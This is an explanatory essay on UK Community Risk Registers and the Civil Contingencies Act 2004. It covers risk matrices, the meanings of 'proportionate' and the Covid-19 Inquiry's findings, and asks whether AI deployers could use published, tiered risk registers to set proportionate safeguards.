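# Community Risk Registers and AI deployers: can published, tiered risk registers make safeguards proportionate?

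## What is a Community Risk Register, and what does it mean for a plan to be proportionate?

A Community Risk Register lists the emergencies that could happen in one area of the United Kingdom, with an estimate of how likely each is and how much harm it would do. The area's emergency services, councils and health bodies write it together and usually publish it, in whole or in part. They do so because the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires them to assess the risk of emergencies, keep plans for dealing with them, and tell the public at least some of what they find.

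The idea is to find out what could go wrong, then prepare in proportion. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) could be asked to do the same. They would publish a register of the harm their systems could do, sorted by severity, and match their safeguards to it. Whether that would work depends partly on what the British duty requires, which is less than it first appears to, and partly on what "in proportion" means, since lawyers and planners use the phrase in at least four ways.

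### What counts as an emergency, and who prepares for it

Under the Act, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in a place in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The Act lists the harms that count as damage to human welfare: death, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, to communications, to transport or to health services. Ministers can amend only part of this list. The cause of the harm is irrelevant, so a software fault that shut a region's hospitals would qualify as readily as a flood. An automated system that wrongly refused loans to a few thousand people scattered across the country probably would not, because nothing on the list clearly covers it.

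An organisation's duty to assess and plan is also limited to emergencies that would seriously obstruct its own work, or that it would want to act on but could not without moving staff and equipment or finding more of them. The duty does not cover a road accident that an ordinary shift can handle.

The organisations fall into two categories. Category 1 responders are the bodies at the core of the response to most emergencies, such as the emergency services, local authorities and NHS bodies, and they have the full set of duties. Category 2 responders, such as transport and utility companies and the Health and Safety Executive (the workplace safety regulator), have the lighter duties of co-operating and sharing information, according to *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's guide to crisis management. Some organisations are included only if they are large enough. Under the *Civil Contingencies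 Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005*, an airport operator counts as a responder only if its airport handled at least 50,000 passengers or 10,000 tonnes of freight and mail in the most recent year with data.

Both categories of responder meet in a Local Resilience Forum. Each police area has one, and England has 38. The Regulations require each forum to hold a meeting at least every six months and invite every member's chief officer to it. London also holds separate meetings for each borough. Wales has the same arrangement and Scotland has a parallel one, but Northern Ireland has no duty to keep a register. The forum is a place to co-operate and has no planning duties of its own. *Chapter 4 Local responder risk assessment duty* (2012), part of the Cabinet Office's statutory guidance on the Act, states that the register belongs to the Category 1 responders collectively. Each council,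 police force or hospital trust keeps its own legal duty to assess and plan.

### How national assessments feed local ones

Local forums start with central government's assessment of the gravest risks to the country. This is a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and the government publishes an external version, most recently as the *National Risk Register 2026*. Forums use both, according to the Cabinet Office in an earlier edition of the register. A lead department is responsible for each risk, and panels of experts under independent chairs review the work, as the Cabinet Office explains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). For each risk, the assessors write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

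The Regulations give ministers two ways to pass this material to responders. A minister may issue guidance on how likely an emergency is or how much damage it would do, which responders must take into account, or an assessment, which they must adopt. The Cabinet Office guidance uses the stricter route for threats, meaning malicious attacks, so forums use the national likelihood unchanged. For hazards such as floods and industrial accidents, forums start with the national figure and may depart from it if the area has an unusual feature that the national assessors missed.

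The Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Multi-Agency Community Risk Register* shows the method at its smallest scale, a single London borough. A working group meets every two years to consider scenarios written by national experts, and judges how likely each is in Hillingdon and what effects it would have there. Responders must give a copy of their area's register to neighbouring areas and, in England, to a minister.

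The registers share some priorities and add local ones. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government reports that every area gives high priority to flooding, interruptions to water supply, outages, pandemics, terrorism and severe weather. Local concerns include fuel deliveries to rural communities in Cumbria, reservoirs and dams in Derbyshire, and fire and safety in high-rise housing in London.

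### The duties, in order

Section 2(1) of the Act first requires a Category 1 responder to assess, "from time to time", the risk of an emergency occurring and the risk that an emergency would call on its own functions. The Act sets no fixed interval, and the Cabinet Office interprets the phrase to mean as often as a responder needs to keep its plans up to date. It recommends, but does not require, a review whenever the annual national guidance comes out.

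The responder must also maintain business continuity plans, so that it can keep working through an emergency, and emergency plans, so that it can deal with the emergency. Under the Act, it must then "consider" whether its assessment makes it "necessary or expedient" to add to those plans or change them. The Regulations also require it to "have regard to" its assessments when it maintains its plans. Neither requires a bigger plan for a graver risk. A fire service that raised its estimate of a risk, reviewed its plan and decided for good reasons not to change it would have done what this step requires.

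The law also does not oblige responders to make emergencies less likely. The Act lists "preventing the emergency" among the purposes of a plan, but the Cabinet Office's *Chapter 5 (Emergency Planning)* (2011) interprets prevention narrowly. It covers prompt action against an emergency that is imminent or predictable, such as deploying ambulance crews ahead of New Year's Eve. It does not cover remedial works against something that might happen one day, so the Act requires a council to plan for a flood but not to build a flood wall.

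Regulation 15 requires the Category 1 responders in an area to co-operate, through their forum, in maintaining a register of the risk assessments each has made. A responder may withhold sensitive information, and each must have regard to the register in its later assessments. Read literally, the regulation makes the register only a collection of risk assessments. In the Cabinet Office's guidance, it is also where responders agree on priorities for planning and resources, decide who will write each plan and, as good practice, record how they have decided to treat each risk. But the guidance states that no statute requires responders to treat the risks, so they are only encouraged to act on what is in the register.

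Then there is publication. Section 2(1)(f) of the Act requires a responder to arrange for the publication of "all or part" of its assessments and plans, in so far as publication is necessary or desirable for preventing an emergency, for reducing or controlling its effects, or for enabling other action in connection with it. It does not mention the register. Responders usually meet the duty by publishing the register or part of it, but the Cabinet Office accepts a published plan that includes a summary of the assessment behind it. (The same chapter later speaks more loosely of a register that responders "have a duty to publish", which is probably how most people remember the rule.)

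Responders must also bear in mind the importance of not alarming the public unnecessarily, and they must generally withhold information that would harm national security, public safety, commercial interests or personal privacy. But Ready Scotland's *Regional Resilience Partnerships Risk Preparedness Assessment guidance* says that sensitive information in an assessment should not prevent publication. Residents can also ask for unpublished material under freedom of information law.

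The purposes in section 2(1)(f) all concern coping with emergencies, and they don't include letting residents judge whether their council has prepared well enough. The tone of some registers fits this. Buckinghamshire Council's *Community Risk Register* page, which describes the register for the Thames Valley, puts reassuring local residents about existing plans first among its aims. Section 10 lets a minister or another responder take a responder that fails in its duties to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland, but gives residents no such right. Some of this may change, as the government called for views in 2026 ahead of a review of the Act, and Defence Online (2026) reports a consultation on a formal role for regional mayors.

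### Four meanings of "proportionate"

Buckinghamshire Council tells residents that risk assessment ensures planning "in proportion to the risk". The word "proportionate" comes from the statutory guidance. It does not appear in the Regulations or in Part 1 of the Act as passed, which contains all the planning duties. Responders must "have regard" to the guidance, which is a weaker obligation than having to follow it. The Cabinet Office's *Emergency preparedness* page still lists the October 2011 and March 2012 versions of the relevant chapters.

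The guidance uses "proportionate" in two senses. One is **proportionate assessment**, where the Cabinet Office asks responders, as far as possible, to match the effort they put into studying a risk to its potential severity. A forum might model a tidal surge for months and deal with a minor landslip in an afternoon. This is somewhat circular, because the working group needs a rough idea of severity before it can decide how hard to look, and a risk that seems small at first will get little of the study that might have shown it to be serious. As a partial remedy, the guidance suggests keeping a list of excluded risks and the reasons for leaving them out, so that somebody can later question the choice, but this is good practice rather than a requirement.

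The other is **proportionate planning**, where the size of the plan should match the size of the risk. People who praise the system usually have this sense in mind, and the Cabinet Office gives it as a main purpose of the risk assessment duty. But the chapter on emergency planning says plans should be realistic as well as proportionate, and based on what the responder can actually provide, including through contractors and help from its neighbours. The Act does not oblige a responder to find from its own resources whatever capability the assessment suggests it needs. A plan that nobody could carry out would not satisfy the law, so a modest, workable plan is better than a complete but unworkable one. This is sensible advice to a council with a small budget, but it also means that a plan can be lawful and still much too small for the risk. The register would then record the gap, but this Act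 would not oblige anyone to close it.

Safety law has a tougher standard, the **gross disproportion test**. Employers in Britain must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Court of Appeal explained what that means in Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road fell on him. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and the employer must justify leaving it out. For example, a machine guard that costs £15,000 and would avert injuries worth £10,000 would fail a plain comparison of costs and benefits. The safety test would probably still require it, because a cost 50% above the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion, although the courts have never fixed a ratio. Section 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act uses the phrase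 "reasonably practicable" in the duty to keep business continuity plans, but not in the duty to keep emergency plans.

Finally, **proportionality in public law** limits what the state may do to people. A public measure that interferes with someone's rights must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim needs. For example, Part 2 of the Act, which is separate from the planning duties, allows ministers to make temporary laws in the worst emergencies. These laws can requisition property or ban travel, but their effect must be "in due proportion" to the emergency. A measure fails this test if it is too strong, whereas precautions fail the gross disproportion test if they are too weak.

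### Developers, deployers and whose risk it is

A developer (a "provider" in European Union law) is an organisation that builds an AI model or system. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. A company such as OpenAI, which trains models and also runs them for customers, is both.

For example, a council that buys a system to rank applications for social housing is the deployer, and the firm that built the system is the developer. Each of the four meanings of "proportionate" applies to a different decision by the council. Proportionate assessment concerns how long it should spend testing the system before use. Proportionate planning concerns how many staff it should keep ready to take over if the system fails. The gross disproportion test, if the law applied it here, would determine whether the council may skip human review of refusals because review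 is expensive. In public law, proportionality concerns whether the council needed to feed so much personal data into the system. A promise to keep "proportionate safeguards" could refer to any of these, so the council could keep it in one sense while breaking it in another.

Whichever sense one chooses, this council's position differs in an important way from its position when preparing for a flood. Responders mostly assess risks that others create or that nobody creates, whereas deployers would be assessing risks that they create themselves by choosing to use a system and deciding how to use it. Leaving prevention out of a duty about storms makes some sense, because no council can stop a storm, but it makes much less sense for a housing system that the council could restrict, redesign or switch off.

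Councils and deployers also have different incentives. A council loses little by rating its flood risk as very high, and may find the rating useful when it asks for money, but a company that rates its own product that way gives customers a reason to leave. Partners with their own stake also review a responder's assessment, so a fire service can tell a council that its estimate looks wrong. A deployer writing a register alone would have no such partner, and might not know enough about the system to write it well, because the developer has much of the relevant knowledge.

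British law already treats risks differently when an identifiable organisation creates them. The Regulations excuse Category 1 responders from their duties under section 2(1) for major accidents at hazardous industrial sites, certain pipeline accidents and radiation emergencies, because other regulations cover these. Those other regulations involve the operators directly, and the Cabinet Office describes them as "in some respects more prescriptive" than the Act. As a source of risk, an AI deployer is more like the operator of a chemical plant than a council that plans for floods.

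## How does a hazard become a risk tier, and a tier a plan?

The method comes from the Cabinet Office's *Local responder risk assessment duty* (2012), although some forums have since adopted newer numbers. It has six steps:

1. Context. A working group of emergency planning officers describes the area: who lives there, which groups are vulnerable, where the supply networks run, and which hazardous sites are close to homes. The group also agrees on how it will judge risks before anyone scores one.
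2. Hazard list. Each responder names the hazards that could cause an emergency in the area within five years. The forum agrees on one list and gives each hazard to a lead assessor. Looking 20 years ahead, for example to ask whether sea defences will still be adequate, is optional.
3. Analysis. The lead assessor defines an outcome, such as a flood covering a certain area, and scores its likelihood and its impact. The outcome has to come first, because nobody can say how likely "flooding" is without saying how much of it. Two floods may also cover the same 100 square miles and do very different damage, depending on where they are.
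4. Evaluation. The group plots the two scores on a risk matrix, reads off the risk tier and enters the result in the register. The forum reviews the result and may amend it.
5. Treatment. The forum compares the capabilities that the risk calls for with those already in place. It then sets a priority, based on the size of the gap and of the risk, and decides who will do what.
6. Review. The forum keeps risk assessment on its agenda and updates the register as risks and capabilities change.

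The fifth step links a tier to a plan, and it is the one that responders may lawfully skip.

Assessors have less freedom over likelihood than over impact. The national likelihood score for a hazard is the highest that experts think any area could have, so a local score for the same scenario should never exceed it. But a forum that writes a scenario for a smaller, local version of the hazard may give it a higher likelihood, because small emergencies happen more often than large ones.

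### The scales and the four tiers

Both scores run from 1 to 5. The table compares the 2012 scales with the likelihood bands in the UK government's 2026 National Risk Register.

| Score | Likelihood over five years (2012) | Likelihood (2026) | Impact (2012), with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible: over 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) | Under 0.2% | Insignificant |
| 2 | Rare: over 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) | 0.2–1% | Minor: no deaths, a few people displaced for less than a day |
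| 3 | Unlikely: over 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 1–5% | Moderate: some deaths, more than 100 people displaced for one to three days |
| 4 | Possible: over 1 in 20 (5%) | 5–25% | Significant: multiple deaths, 100 to 500 people displaced for over a week |
| 5 | Probable: over 1 in 2 (50%) | Over 25% | Catastrophic: many deaths, more than 500 people displaced for a long time |

The 2012 guidance gives only the lower limit of each likelihood band, so each band presumably runs up to the start of the next. Its impact scale also covers economic and environmental damage. Events that score 1 or 2 for impact usually won't qualify as emergencies, so responders may have no duty to plan for them, however likely they are.

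Each 2026 band starts at five times the likelihood of the one before, down from ten times in 2012. The top band now starts at only 25% because, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains, every risk in the national assessment is relatively unlikely. The government assesses the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but of malicious attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. If a cyberattack and a flood both score 3 and are at the same point in the band, the cyberattack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

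The matrix converts each pair of scores into one of four tiers, and the 2012 guidance attaches a level of effort to each:

- Low: normal or generic arrangements, with minimal monitoring unless a later assessment shows a substantial change.
- Medium: monitoring, and some thought about whether generic plans will cover the risk.
- High: at least a generic plan shared between agencies, with training, exercises and regular monitoring. Responders should also consider ways to reduce or eliminate the risk.
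- Very high: immediate attention. Responders should have joint planning, training and exercises in place, and should consider a plan specific to the risk.

These requirements are loose. In practice, the top two tiers differ mainly in how soon responders address the risk and whether they consider writing a specific plan for it.

The guidance defines risk as the product of likelihood and impact, but multiplying the scores does not give the tier. An event that scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact rates medium, while one that scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact rates very high, although both multiply to 10. The Cabinet Office describes this as giving impact a "slightly greater weighting", but a difference of two tiers seems more than slight.

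The example, in paragraph 4.53, also contains a numbering error. It labels the less likely event "Unlikely" and numbers it 2, but on the annex's scale "Unlikely" is 3 and 2 is "Rare". This leaves unclear whether a catastrophe with a 1-in-1,000 chance over five years, which is "Rare", belongs in the top tier. The London Resilience Partnership's *London Risk Register* (2025) avoids the problem by rating a catastrophic event very high whether its likelihood score is 2 or 3.

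### One river, two floods

The guidance includes an example assessment of flooding on "River W". A flood covering 10 square miles is probable (5) and would have a significant impact (4), so its risk is rated very high. A flood covering 50 square miles has a negligible likelihood (1) but would have a catastrophic impact (5), so its risk is rated medium.

"Probable" means a chance above 50%, and "negligible" means one between 0.005% and 0.05%. The smaller flood is therefore at least 1,000 times as likely as the larger one (50 ÷ 0.05), and could be nearly 20,000 times as likely (100 ÷ 0.005). With the same two scores on the 2026 bands, the minimum would be only 125 times as likely (25 ÷ 0.2).

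It is reasonable for a council to prepare first for the flood it will probably see, but both ratings are for the same river, and the tier depends on how the assessor divides the hazard into scenarios. If the assessor had recorded only the larger flood, flooding on River W would have been a medium risk. The guidance describes medium risks as ones that "may cause upset and inconvenience in the short term", which is an odd description of a flood that could kill many people and leave a community unable to function without help. Nothing about the river determines whether the line between scenarios should be at 10 square miles, 50 or somewhere in between.

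The guidance deals with this by letting assessors record several outcomes for one hazard, but the forum may decide to carry only a few of them into the register. The guidance's specimen register, which has just four entries, lists the 10-square-mile flood and leaves out the catastrophic one. Anyone reading only that register would not know that the larger flood had been considered.

Dividing a hazard by place can have a similar effect. Suppose three towns on a river each have an independent 25% chance of flooding in the next five years. If the register lists the towns separately, each flood is "possible" and scores 4. A single entry for all three would be "probable" and score 5, because the chance that at least one town floods is 58%. Each flood alone would do less damage than all three together, so the separate entries might have lower impact scores too.

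National assessors score every risk at its reasonable worst-case scenario because they might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to a government account of the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). They add a second scenario only if its impacts would be substantially different or it would need significantly different planning. Scoring every risk this way makes the comparison fairer, but someone still has to decide which worst case is reasonable, and that decision mattered a great deal in planning for a pandemic.

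### Common consequences, prevention and excluded risks

Three features of the method would affect anyone who tried to copy it for AI. Responders prepare for the consequences that emergencies share, whatever the cause, and this feature shapes the plans most. A flood, a gas leak and an unexploded bomb can all force people out of their homes, so one evacuation plan can cover all three. The Cabinet Office calls this approach a fundamental principle of emergency planning, and national government plans in the same way.

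Using the same controls for several risks saves a lot of work, but it also loosens the link between a tier and a plan. The London Resilience Partnership rates a fire in a high-rise block of flats, with up to 150 deaths, as very high. It rates a fire in a care home or hospital, with up to 20 deaths, as high, and a fire at a landfill or waste site as medium. All three entries list the same controls, from the fire safety laws to the frameworks for mass fatalities and humanitarian assistance, so nobody could work out the tier from the list. The list doesn't show how many crews would attend or how often they train, so London may not have prepared equally for all three.

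For an AI deployer, the approach would suit outages better than wrong answers. A council whose benefits system stops working needs staff who can process claims by hand, whether the cause is a bug, a cyberattack or a bankrupt supplier. If the system keeps running but gives wrong answers, the same staff could help, but only after somebody noticed the errors.

Responders also have no duty to make a hazard less likely. The London Resilience Partnership explains that the controls in its register deal with consequences, so unlike those in many other risk registers, they are not meant to lower the scores. Some entries do list preventive measures, such as food safety law and planning rules for new buildings. A risk can therefore keep the same tier however good or bad the plan for it is. That does little harm with storms, as long as readers don't mistake the tier for a measure of preparedness. But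 if a deployer restricted or redesigned a risky system, a score like this would not reflect the change.

Finally, some risks never reach the register. The Cabinet Office warns that events with low likelihood and high impact, such as an asteroid strike, will not score highly, which implies that planning for them is not worthwhile. It does not want forums to exclude all such events, and asks them to judge carefully how unlikely an event must be before they leave it out.

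Some forums keep the optional list of excluded risks, such as the "Risks Not Applicable and Removed" section of the Sutton Borough Resilience Forum's *Sutton Borough Risk Register* (2024). A risk may be excluded for an uncontroversial reason, such as a borough having no coast, but excluding one as too unlikely is a judgement that may be wrong. AI deployers would probably make more of these judgements, because they have much less history to go on than flood planners do. Without a list, an outsider could not tell whether a deployer had considered a harm and dismissed it or had never thought of it.

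### Surface water flooding in London

In the London register, for example, surface water flooding (entry R75c) scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which puts it in the very high tier. This kind of flooding happens when rain falls faster than drains and soil can take it in. Local authorities in the south-west of the city lead the assessment.

The flood scenario describes a warm, unstable summer atmosphere producing bursts of heavy rain over a large metropolitan area, but gives no figure for the area under water, the homes damaged or the people hurt. The entry for high-rise fires, by contrast, gives numbers of deaths and casualties. So a resident could not check the flood scores against the published description. According to the statutory guidance, likelihood is hard to assess without a defined outcome.

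London's register uses the same percentage bands for likelihood as the national register, but defines them as the chance in a single year rather than over five years. London and the UK government both give surface water flooding a 3, which means a chance of 1% to 5%. If that is London's chance per year, it comes to between about 5% and 23% over five years, almost exactly the national band for a 4. If both were right about the same scenario, London alone would flood more often than the whole country. London probably adopted the national score and labelled the period differently, especially as its own description of the method refers in one place to a five-year period. This may not have changed any plans, but a reader who takes the label literally will think the flood is about five times as likely as the national assessors do.

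The controls listed in the entry are four flood and water laws, forecasts and warnings, planning rules for new buildings, local and national flood plans, and two London-wide frameworks. One of these frameworks, the Flood Response Framework, appears to be the London Resilience Partnership's *London Strategic Flood Response Framework* (2022). Its version history gives some idea of what changes a plan. In 2019 the partnership revised it after a summit on heavy rainfall, changed the triggers for action to focus on a flood's forecast impact, and updated the flood scenarios taken from the risk register. It reviewed the framework again after surface water floods hit London in July 2021. The register's descriptions of floods fed into the plan, but the history doesn't list a change of tier as a reason for any revision, and experience of real floods seems to have had more influence.

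The tier is supposed to determine automatically at least how often assessors review a risk. Under London's rules, they review risks in the top two tiers every year and the rest every two years. Surface water flooding is rated very high, but its entry lists its last review as September 2023 and its next as September 2025. A simultaneous loss of fixed and mobile communications, rated high, was due for review in September 2024, but the register published in January 2025 shows no review since 2023.

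London's public register also stops before the fifth step. The Cabinet Office's specimen register has columns for the capability each risk requires, the controls already in place, the further treatment needed and the priority. Of these, London publishes only the controls. The London Resilience Forum periodically assesses gaps in capability, but the entry omits the results, so a reader can see that a flood plan exists but not whether it is big enough. The scores have not changed. The London Assembly's *How resilient is London to major risks?* (2026) still describes surface water flooding as medium likelihood and high impact.

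### The limits of risk matrices

Some problems come from the mathematics of the grid and would remain even if every assessor were careful and consistent. The best-known critique, Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), shows that a matrix can put very different risks in the same cell and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Both faults are easy to reproduce with the 2012 scales. This example compares three possible floods by the expected number of people displaced for more than a week, which is the chance of the flood multiplied by the number it would displace. It assumes that the other kinds of harm would give the same impact score.

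| Flood | Chance over five years | People displaced | Scores (likelihood, impact) | Tier | Expected number displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 110 | 4, 4 | Very high | 6.6 |
| B | 45% | 480 | 4, 4 | Very high | 216 |
| C | 4% | 480 | 3, 4 | High | 19.2 |

Floods A and B share a cell, although B is about 33 times as large a risk. Flood C is nearly three times as large a risk as A but gets a lower tier, because its likelihood falls just below the 5% line. These comparisons multiply likelihood by severity. A planner might give severity extra weight, since a rare disaster can deserve more attention than its average suggests. That would make C's lower tier even harder to justify, because C is more severe than A.

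Cox also found that matrices do worst when the more frequent harms are the milder ones. In a simple two-by-two matrix, likelihood and severity might each run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high. A risk with two low scores rates low, and a risk with one high score rates medium. If every risk's two scores add up to 0.75, a risk with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 rates medium, and the product of its scores is 0.035. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 rates low, but its product is 0.14, four times as large. Under that condition every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a planner who trusted the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random. Real hazards never follow such an exact pattern, but small floods are more common than large ones, and the same is true of most emergencies.

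Cox also points out that a tier doesn't show what a precaution would cost or how much harm it would prevent, and a proportionate response depends on both. If £10,000 of sandbags would halve a medium risk, and no affordable measure would reduce a very high one, the money should probably go to the medium risk. Matching effort to tiers would send it to the very high risk instead.

Scores also depend on judgement, which can differ between people looking at the same risk. The Cabinet Office's specimen register rates a motorway accident with up to 10 deaths and 20 people in hospital as very high, while the London Resilience Partnership rates one with up to 10 deaths and 20 serious injuries as medium. The main difference is the impact score, which is 4 in the specimen and 2 in London, perhaps because London combines six categories of impact into one score. Local forums also convert scores into tiers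 differently. The scores that make the 50-square-mile flood a medium risk in the guidance would make it a high risk in London. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the national likelihood bands but names its tiers low, moderate, severe and critical.

Ratings can be inconsistent even within one register. The Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register* (2025) scores a gas supply failure 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and rates it high. It gives the same scores to a large aircraft incident near an airport (Heathrow is in the borough) but rates it medium. This could be a mistake or a deliberate judgement, but identical scores cannot lead to different tiers if the forum applies one matrix throughout.

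Defenders of matrices can reply that these criticisms take matrices too literally. On this view, a matrix is meant to structure a discussion in which the police, the council and the hospital look at the same list, state their assumptions and argue about the risks that seem out of place. The Cabinet Office's guidance partly supports this reading. In it, the Cabinet Office accepts that risks with low likelihood and very high impact "defy simple categorisation", and lets the forum amend the results. The guidance's specimen register also lists priority in a separate column. The river flood and the motorway accident both rate very high, but the flood has priority 2 and the accident priority 3, the same as a chemical release that rates only high.

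I find nothing wrong with that defence where a group of people with different knowledge really does discuss the results and can overrule them.

It is much weaker where a tier triggers an obligation automatically. If a law required human review only for AI systems in the top tier, the difference between a 4% and a 6% chance of harm could determine whether a deployer had to pay for reviewers, and the deployer would often define the scenario itself.

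## Did UK emergency plans match the risks?

Two public inquiries have studied this question in detail, one into the Covid-19 pandemic and one into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London. Both found that the plans fell well short. Officials misjudged or missed some risks, and did too little about other problems they knew about. Publishing a risk register for AI might therefore expose bad assessments, but it would not make anyone act on the risks that were assessed correctly.

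### Two scenarios for a new disease

The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In 2019, many people in the UK and abroad had believed the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic.

The national assessors used two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in humans. One was an influenza pandemic, and the other was only a limited outbreak of an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. In the table, casualties are people who are harmed but do not die.

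| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, the official count of UK deaths involving Covid-19 was about 225,700. This was more than 1,100 times the figure in the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease, and a little over a quarter of the figure for pandemic influenza. The comparison with influenza is loose, because the influenza figure was for a pandemic without countermeasures, while the Covid-19 count reflects the effects of lockdowns and vaccines.

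The Department of Health based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002–03 and killed 774, none of them in the UK. In 2013 the department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that an event of this kind was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The assessors still had to enter a number, and a planner who saw only "200 deaths" would have had little reason to suspect how uncertain the experts were.

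There was no scenario for a large non-influenza pandemic because officials assumed the influenza scenario would represent all pandemics well enough. Such a pandemic was not too rare to include. In 2014 and 2016 the assessors excluded risks with less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of occurring over five years. Even a pandemic that came once in 1,000 years would have about a 1-in-200 chance over that period, 100 times the threshold. As with the two floods on River W, the assessment depended heavily on how someone had divided the hazard into scenarios.

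There were reasons to assume that a plan for influenza would work for other respiratory pandemics. Experts across the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Any severe respiratory pandemic will also fill hospitals and keep people off work, so one plan for these common consequences could seem sufficient. But doctors had antiviral drugs for influenza and an established way of making vaccines against it. In early 2020 they had neither for the new coronavirus, so slowing its spread depended much more on testing, contact tracing and keeping people apart.

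SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks. Hallett therefore rejects the claim, made to the Inquiry by several government departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. From 2016 to 2020, Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments. She gave the Inquiry a better argument, that no government can plan for everything. The system was meant to build general capabilities that responders could adapt quickly, and the unit did not have the staff to write many more scenarios.

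That answer depends on capabilities that did not exist. Hallett found that planners had paid far too little attention to the most obvious one, a system for testing, tracing and isolating people that the government could expand in a pandemic.

### Why a top risk had the wrong plan

Influenza had been near the top of the national assessment for years and, as expected for a top-tier risk, it had its own UK-wide strategy, published in 2011, and a series of exercises. Effort therefore matched the tier, but planners can only use a tier to decide how much to do, because what they prepare for depends on the scenario and the assumptions behind it.

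The 2011 strategy assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths. Planners aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Hallett points out that when officials described the UK as well prepared, they meant that it should be able to manage deaths on this scale, not that it could prevent them.

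The strategy treated containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their lives and rely on voluntary compliance with its advice. The strategy did not mention suppression, which means cutting infections so sharply that the epidemic shrinks. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that this was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to have a plan for when everything else failed.

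The strategy listed proportionality as one of its three principles and defined it as doing no more and no less than the known risks required. But Hallett says one of the strategy's main flaws was that it did not consider whether the response would be proportionate.

The assessors also treated countermeasures differently in the two scenarios. They left them out of the estimate of 820,000 influenza deaths, because their effect would depend on the virus. But they reached the 2019 estimate of 200 deaths from an emerging disease by assuming that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. This inconsistency defeated the purpose of scoring every risk at its reasonable worst case. Hallett found that the assessments did not always make such assumptions clear. An AI deployer could make the same mistake by rating one system as it would behave without safeguards and another as it behaves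 with them.

The planners did not study the effects of restricting daily life because they did not expect to do it. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned Hammond that the national assessment did not capture the links between risks well enough. Hammond agreed that this was worth exploring, but the pandemic began about six months later. Lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, but in April 2022 a government board noted that there was still no full risk assessment of lockdowns and similar measures.

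Most of the plans also did not define vulnerable groups. The rest defined vulnerability only by medical conditions and left out poverty and other social causes.

### Warnings that officials did not act on

Officials had long known about some of these faults. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to swine flu, worried that people might treat reasonable worst-case scenarios as predictions. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that departments used the national assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He told Cabinet Office officials much the same twice in 2014. In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment discussed prevention but was concerned that covering it might make the document less agile.

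Northern Ireland's failure was simpler, and a better risk matrix would not have prevented it, because the assessment was right. In its 2018/19 risk register, the Department of Health warned that health and social care might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. Hallett found that the department did too little about this "crucial warning", and officials explained that it lacked the resources.

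The Welsh Government's corporate risk register gave misleading scores. It named pandemic influenza in 2014, but by 2019 it used the phrase "disruption event" to cover every kind of civil emergency. The scores suggested that the government had become better at limiting the effects of a pandemic, but the government's most senior official later accepted that the scores should have been higher.

Between 2008 and 2019, the national assessments also repeatedly stated that the Department of Health had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for it, the government could not produce a UK-wide plan for SARS, MERS or any similar disease, and Hallett is not satisfied that one ever existed. The Inquiry received only interim plans from two health agencies, one of them marked as an internal document.

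Any register that lists controls, as London's does, could include a plan that nobody could find in an emergency. If a company using AI wrote "human review" next to a risk, an outsider could not tell whether anyone was doing it.

Mistakes in the national assessment also spread, because the devolved governments copied it. The Scottish Government's 2018 risk assessment mainly replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones. The Welsh Government relied on the UK assessment, Northern Ireland followed the UK method, and all three adopted the 2011 influenza strategy. This was a common-cause failure, in which one badly chosen scenario left four governments unprepared in the same way. Something similar could happen if thousands of AI deployers copied their risk assessments from the same developer.

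### What the government has changed since Covid-19

Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a range of scenarios for each risk, including what could be done to prevent them. She also called for an independent statutory body on preparedness and an end to making one lead department responsible for planning for a whole-system emergency.

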